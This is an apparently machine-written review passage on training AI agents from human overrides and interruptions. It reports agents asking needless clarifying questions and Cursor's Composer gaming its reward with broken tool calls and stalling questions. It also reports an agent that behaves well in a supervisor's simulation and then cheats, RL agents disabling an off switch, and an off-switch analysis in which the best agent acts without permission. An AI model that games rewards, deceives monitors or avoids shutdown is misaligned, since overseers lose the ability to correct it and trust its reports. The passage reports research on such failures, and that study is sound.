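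The same weakness appears in the refund example. "Pay refunds" is a feature the agent knows, and it explains the supervisor's correction perfectly, so a measure of fit would not show a problem. Bobu and colleagues also assumed that the robot knew where every object was. Their method can detect a missing feature, but they did not design it to detect a wrong input.

### Changing the scene instead of the motion

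Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, proposed a different kind of correction. The robot repeats the same movement in a virtual scene while the person rearranges the objects around it, until the movement becomes acceptable. Since the movement doesn't change, only the objects the person moved can explain the edit.

The researchers tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that it could ignore. When the corrections moved the arm away from both objects, none of the four learning models identified the laptop as the only object to avoid. When the edits moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, two learned to avoid too large an area, and the fourth, an older method, failed to link the edits to the laptop. The successful model used measurements that the researchers chose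 by hand, such as the distance from the robot's hand to each object. The researchers made all the corrections and edits themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would make such useful edits.

Supervisors of LLM agents could borrow the idea. In the refund example, the supervisor could change the delivery date in the tool's result and let the agent try again, instead of changing the agent's answer. If the agent then gave a refund, the correction would contain good evidence that the date was the problem. This is a small version of rerunning the agent with one thing changed, done while the supervisor still has the courier's page open.

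### Needless questions in five model families

Even when the agent is at fault, developers can train the wrong part of it. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied agents that ask for clarification when a request is already clear. For example, a user might write "ship the draft addressed to Sam" when there is only one such draft, and the agent asks which one.

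In a small test environment, the agent sees a one-line request and three items, then replies with either an action or a question. Each request comes in two versions with the same wording, one where a single item fits and one where the request is ambiguous.

A fixed rule simulated the supervisor. Given the item the request referred to, it determined whether to intervene and supplied the correct action. An independent annotator who judged 60 of the cases agreed closely with the rule (kappa 0.90), as did one of the researchers (0.93).

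They considered 13 model families and used five, because the method needs models that sometimes ask and sometimes act on clear requests. Most of the others always asked, never asked or could not keep to the reply format. Four of the five asked needlessly in more than 80% of clear cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so in 36%.

To find out why, Zavattari and colleagues trained two probes on each model's internal activations. One predicted whether the model was about to ask, and the other whether the request was ambiguous. In four model families, the ambiguity probe gave similar readings whether the model went on to ask or to act. These models represented the request as clear and asked anyway. In Phi-4, the readings were much closer to "ambiguous" when the model asked, so it seems to have been unsure.

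The researchers then directly shifted the activations linked to asking, which turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the family. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect, but the researchers tried those only at a milder strength. At that strength, shifting the activations linked to asking changed 12% to 20% of the questions in four families and 75% in Phi-4. Shifting the activations linked to ambiguity removed at most one of about 75 questions. The researchers report that test in both directions for only two of the four families, so the evidence that this representation has no influence is weaker for the other two.

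A developer who read only the log would probably conclude that these agents could not tell clear requests from ambiguous ones, and would train a better ambiguity detector. But in four of the five families, the agents could already tell them apart. All five families would be labeled "model error", although Phi-4 needs a different fix from the other four.

The researchers also tried correcting one model, Qwen2.5-3B, while it ran. They shifted its activations only when the probes indicated that the request was clear and the model was about to ask. In three repetitions with 200 new requests each, failures fell from 86–95 to 16–24 per repetition, but the agent acted slightly more often when it should have asked. By comparison, telling the agent in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions led to more interventions in every repetition.

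### Training on the corrections

Zavattari and colleagues also trained each model on the rule's corrections and on the model's own replies in cases that needed no correction. They trained one version by changing all the model's layers, which is ordinary imitation, and another by changing only the layers around the point where shifting the activations had stopped the questions. A trained model passed if it needed at most half as many interventions, halved a combined measure of the supervisor's work, lost no more than 10 of about 100 justified questions, and kept its other abilities.

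| Model | Selected layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Failed all 3, with too few justified questions |
| Gemma 2 2B | Failed its only run and never asked anything | Passed its only run |
| OLMo 3 7B | Failed all 3, with too few justified questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Failed all 3, with far too few justified questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

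Ordinary imitation is therefore the better default, although it failed every time on Qwen. Several of the failures happened because the model learned "ask less" from corrections meant to teach "act when the request is clear". The researchers wrote down two rules in advance for predicting which method would work on a new model, and both were wrong.

These results come from small models handling simple requests, with tools that could not fail and a supervisor that could not make mistakes. The study always used each model's most likely reply, so it did not test the variation that many deployed agents show. Its measure of the supervisor's work counts a needless question as heavily as an action on an ambiguous request, though the action could do far more damage. It is still unknown whether the method would work on logs of real overrides.

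### Repeated questions

The researchers had originally planned to study a different fault, in which the agent asked a justified question, received the answer and asked again. This happened in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The harness had not been showing the agent its own earlier question, so the agent appeared unable to use the answer. When the researchers added the earlier question to the prompt, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they tested.

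The fault was in the harness, and a small change to the prompt fixed it. Training the models on corrections instead might have taught them never to ask a second question, even when one was necessary.

Imitation training later made the models repeat their questions again. After training on all layers, Qwen did so in 9 to 15 of every 100 cases, up from none before. In one run with Mistral Nemo, the number rose from 8 to 21. By then the harness was showing the model its earlier question, so this time the cause was in the model's weights. A supervisor would have seen the same repeated question whether the cause was the harness or the weights.

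Another harness fault nearly distorted the training results. With OLMo 3, the harness did not stop reading at the end of the agent's reply, so it attached the next word to the item's name and turned "d1" into "d1user". Correct actions then counted as failures, which made the untrained model look worse than it was and would have exaggerated the benefit of training. The researchers noticed because the untrained model did worse in the evaluation than it had when they collected the data. Before training on corrections, any team can run the unchanged agent through the evaluation and check that it fails about as often as it did in the original log.

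## Training agents on overrides as penalties

A correction gives the agent an example to imitate or evidence about a goal. A bare stop or rejection gives it neither, but developers can still use it in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose actions that earn a high score, called the reward. They give accepted work a positive reward and an override a negative one. In a policy-gradient method, a common choice for language models, each action then changes the model as follows:

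change in weights = α × (reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(action | input)

Here π(action | input) is the probability that the model chooses the action given its input, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. α controls the size of the update, and the baseline is typically an average reward. An override therefore makes the action less likely when the model receives a similar input. Like the formula for reward inference, this one has no term for a faulty tool or a mistaken supervisor.

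### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, trains its own model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Cursor's software collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version of the model and converts what users did into rewards. The developers update the weights, run tests to check that the new version isn't worse, and release it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version they are training. With older data, training could more easily push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

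Compared with the previous version, the agent made edits that stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, received 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies from users, and responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. An edit can also stay in the codebase because nobody has read it.

The main argument for this kind of training is that real users are hard to simulate. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that any deployed system that keeps receiving feedback should keep learning from it. One of its examples is Cursor's autocomplete tool, which learned from accepted and rejected suggestions. After this training, the tool showed 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. A tool can easily raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestion when it is unsure, though that is probably what autocomplete users want.

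A user who does nothing is harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar autocomplete plugin that reports a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. It would therefore report a rejection when someone stops to answer the phone. Long suggestions also take longer to read, so a model trained on these reports might learn to write short ones whether or not users prefer them.

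### Votes and hints in OpenClaw-RL

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains personal agents in a similar way, and includes the instructions given to the system's judge. After each action, the judge reads the user's reply or the tool's output and votes +1, −1 or 0. Under its instructions, a request for a change always counts as negative feedback.

| What happens next | Vote | What the vote can miss |
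|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a change | −1 | The user may want something new |
| The user rephrases the request | −1 | The first request may have been unclear |
| A tool returns an error that the agent's action caused | −1 | The judge may not be able to tell what caused it |
| A tool returns a result without an error | +1 | The result may be out of date |
| The reply neither confirms nor denies success | 0 | The user may not have noticed a mistake |

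In the duplicate-order example, the lookup tool returns the nine o'clock list without an error, so the lookup gets +1. The agent then picks order 102, and the supervisor writes "103, not 102", so that choice gets −1. This scoring penalizes a reasonable decision and rewards the step that brought in the stale data.

If the reply says how to improve, the judge also writes a short hint. The system adds the hint to the model's original prompt, measures how this changes the probability of each word, and trains the model to make similar choices without the hint. The system drops neutral turns that produce no hint.

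To test the system, the researchers had a language model play a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. Each had a fixed preference, such as answers without bold text or comments with warm phrases. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first reply met the preference in three consecutive sessions. When the three users shared one model, this took 10.3 sessions on average with rewards and hints, 14.1 with rewards alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Agents that stored preferences in memory without training took 14.5 or 14.9. When each user had a separate model, training with rewards and hints took 15.0 sessions and the memory systems took 15.1, so training had almost no advantage.

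These users never changed their minds, and their tools did not give them stale data. The results show that an agent can learn quickly from justified complaints, but they do not show what it learns from unjustified ones.

### Broken calls and unnecessary questions

Cursor's first failure occurred because its developers originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so let it avoid a negative reward.

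Cursor has not published its reward values, so suppose the reward is +1 for accepted work, −1 for an override and 0 for a discarded run. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average reward for an honest attempt is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

| Rule for broken calls | Honest attempt | Broken call | When a broken call pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the run | 2p − 1 | 0 | When p is below one half |
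| Penalise the call | 2p − 1 | −1 | Never |

With a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.4 on average, so breaking the call is better by 0.4. The threshold can be even higher because a discarded run produces no update, which has the same effect as a reward equal to the baseline. If the baseline is an average of 0.4 across all tasks, training discourages honest attempts at any task with a chance of success below 70%.

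Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. This removes the incentive, but it can penalise an agent for a tool's failure. Suppose the agent makes a correct call, the tool fails 20% of the time, and the software records each failure as a broken call. An attempt now scores 0.8 × (2p − 1) − 0.2 on average, which is below zero unless p is at least 62.5%. If the agent has another way to score zero, it will learn to avoid some tasks that it would complete more often than not when the tool works.

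The harness can separate most of these cases by checking the call against the tool's definition. It should penalize malformed calls but not valid calls to a broken service. But discarding the valid calls that failed can also distort learning. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which, leaving aside a discount for delay, one action is worth 1/2 and another 1/3. The second action sometimes leads to a state where a person always interrupts the agent. After developers delete those runs, only the good outcomes remain, and the action appears to be worth 2/3. The agent then prefers it and gets interrupted more often. Similarly, if large requests tend to crash a tool, deleting the crashes makes large requests look better than they are. Repairing the tool and scoring a rerun would avoid both problems but take more work.

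The same choice comes up with runs that exceed a length limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that some developers exclude such runs, and that one group found excluding them made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from excluding them and kept them in.

Composer's second failure was that it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged further questions. Without a correction, the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply. The developers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, but they have not published the new formula.

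One possible fix is to apply a small penalty to each question and give the question credit for the edit that follows. If an answer raises the chance of success from p to p′, asking is worthwhile if 2(p′ − p) exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the answer must raise the chance by more than 5 percentage points. Asking which kettle to cancel would easily pass that threshold, but a question that only delays a hard task would not. The penalty has to stay small because Zavattari and colleagues' models sometimes also asked fewer justified questions when they learned to ask fewer needless ones.

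Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, and that each trick amounts to a bug report. That is plausible for these two failures, since users notice when an agent stops editing. Users are less likely to expose a trick that leaves them satisfied with bad work.

### Penalties for faults outside the model

Some mistaken penalties do little lasting harm. Because the kettle shop's lookup tool was faulty, the supervisor changed 10 of the agent's 40 offers of store credit to refunds. Offering store credit earns an average reward of (30 − 10) / 40 = 0.5, while offering refunds would have earned −0.5. The agent therefore keeps following the rule, unlike one that imitates only the corrections. That would change if the tool got more than half of the dates wrong.

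Suppose a share e of all rewards have the wrong sign, regardless of what the agent did. Each action's average reward is then multiplied by 1 − 2e. As long as e is below one half, the best action still has the highest average reward, but the gaps between actions shrink. For two actions that each succeed about half the time, the developers need roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many examples to tell which is better, or four times as many if a quarter of the rewards are wrong. Outages that are equally likely whatever the agent does have a similar effect.

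Jackson and colleagues call their reward noisy and say that training needs large batches to make progress. OpenClaw-RL updates a personal agent after every 16 examples, so a few mistaken penalties could determine the direction of an update.

An experiment with OpenClaw-RL's hints gives some idea of how much poor feedback harms training. The system normally writes several hints and picks the one that best fits the words the model was already likely to produce. With this method, a larger model needed 12.4 sessions on average. Picking hints at random raised the average to 16.1, which cancelled the whole benefit of hints, since the model needed 15.8 with rewards alone. In larger training runs, random choice also made training unstable. These hints were badly chosen rather than false, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about penalties for the wrong cause.

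Errors that depend on the agent's behaviour are more dangerous, because more data reinforces them. Suppose an agent can look up a delivery date or ask the customer for it. It decides correctly 95% of the time when the lookup returns the right date, and 80% of the time after asking. If the tool returns a wrong date for a fifth of lookups, and the supervisor overrides every resulting decision, only 76% of lookups lead to decisions the supervisor accepts, so the agent learns to ask customers instead. This is sensible while the tool is broken, but after the repair the agent may use the tool too rarely to discover that it works.

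Mistakes by supervisors can have the same effect. In the earlier comparison of two versions of an agent, supervisors caught 80% of the plainer version's model errors but only 40% of the more persuasive version's. If every error they miss counts as accepted work, a plainer version that is wrong 30% of the time earns 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.52 on average. The persuasive version earns more than that as long as it is wrong less than 60% of the time, so training on overrides would favour it even if it made nearly twice as many mistakes.

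### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

An agent that loses reward when someone stops it can avoid the loss by doing better work or by preventing the stop. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong looked for algorithms that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes in therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes in is the more important job.

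Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, rather than as an event in its environment. Whether the agent learns from it then depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. They move each estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

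Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent took next

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If a supervisor forces the next action, Sarsa uses that action in its estimate, while Q-learning always assumes the best next action. Safe Sarsa, a small change to Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the estimate with one the agent would have chosen. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa both end up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt them again.

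The proof depends on strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who always stopped the agent in a certain state would prevent that exploration, so early in training the stop button must sometimes have no effect. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) objects that the method works only if developers relax this restriction on the button slowly enough. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, and they leave open whether the result extends to methods that adjust the policy directly, such as policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies policy-gradient methods as unsafe in this sense, although a simple change can sometimes fix them. Composer 2's developers use a policy-gradient method, so the proof does not cover a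 model like theirs.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four algorithms in a small environment with a defective reward. The agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and cheating earned one point more than honest work in both. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor simulated its behaviour and, if it cheated, stopped it with a 3-point penalty. "Virtual Sarsa" in the table resembles Safe Sarsa, while "empirical Sarsa" learns from the forced actions. Evolution strategies search for the behaviour that earns the most points.

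| Algorithm | What it learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Choose reality and try to cheat, so the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Choose the simulation and cheat there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Choose reality, behave well in the supervisor's simulation, then cheat | 3 |

Working honestly in reality would have earned 2, but no algorithm learned to do so. Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 training runs. The one that maximised reward learned to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because they cheat openly, which shows the supervisor that the reward is defective.

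Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In another test, an agent could disable its off switch, and in a third it could drink whisky that made its later actions partly random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not disable the switch, but they drank the whisky. Agents trained with the other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Both the off switch and the whisky replace the agent's chosen actions, so an algorithm that ignores one also ignores the other unless the designers specify which to count as part of the environment.

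How to treat an override in training therefore depends on why the supervisor stopped the agent. The warehouse robot should learn nothing from being stopped because of rain, but an agent that chose the wrong order from an up-to-date list should learn from being stopped.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give an agent a reason to value overrides. The agent's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

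Suppose the shop's agent is 80% sure that it has found the duplicate order. Cancelling the right order is worth 1 and cancelling the wrong one is worth −3. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a supervisor who always decides correctly, only correct cancellations go ahead, so waiting is worth 0.8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

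The result depends on the override being evidence about the action. If the supervisor pressed stop at random, waiting would never be better than the best alternative. A reward based only on overrides has a different problem, because it treats a mistake that nobody stops as accepted work. Waiting then earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while cancelling before the supervisor can react earns 1.

Human error weakens the argument for waiting. If the supervisor decides wrongly with probability h, whichever order the agent has chosen, the agent in the example should still wait as long as h is below about 43%. If it is 95% sure of its choice, it should wait only if h is below about 14%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler on board, which should not offer the child an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that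 a robot that infers an imperfect person's preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But the paper also shows that the robot performs worse if its model of what the person cares about is wrong, so a confident agent isn't necessarily right to resist.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, also objects that an agent might not value learning about human preferences, and that even if it does, it might not learn the real ones. The theorem describes an agent that already has the right aim, and penalising overrides does not by itself give an agent that aim. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

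The game also assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files that works properly on either the old or the new version of an operating system. The agent knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely:

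| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks permission without saying which code it has, the user should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even with a perfectly rational user, the best agent sometimes acts without permission.

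Giving the user more information does not always make the agent defer more, and a limited communication channel between them can even make it defer less. But if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave the decision to the user without loss. In the duplicate-order case, the agent would show the supervisor both the order it had picked and the list it was using. The supervisor could then compare the list with the live order page and see that the list was out of date.
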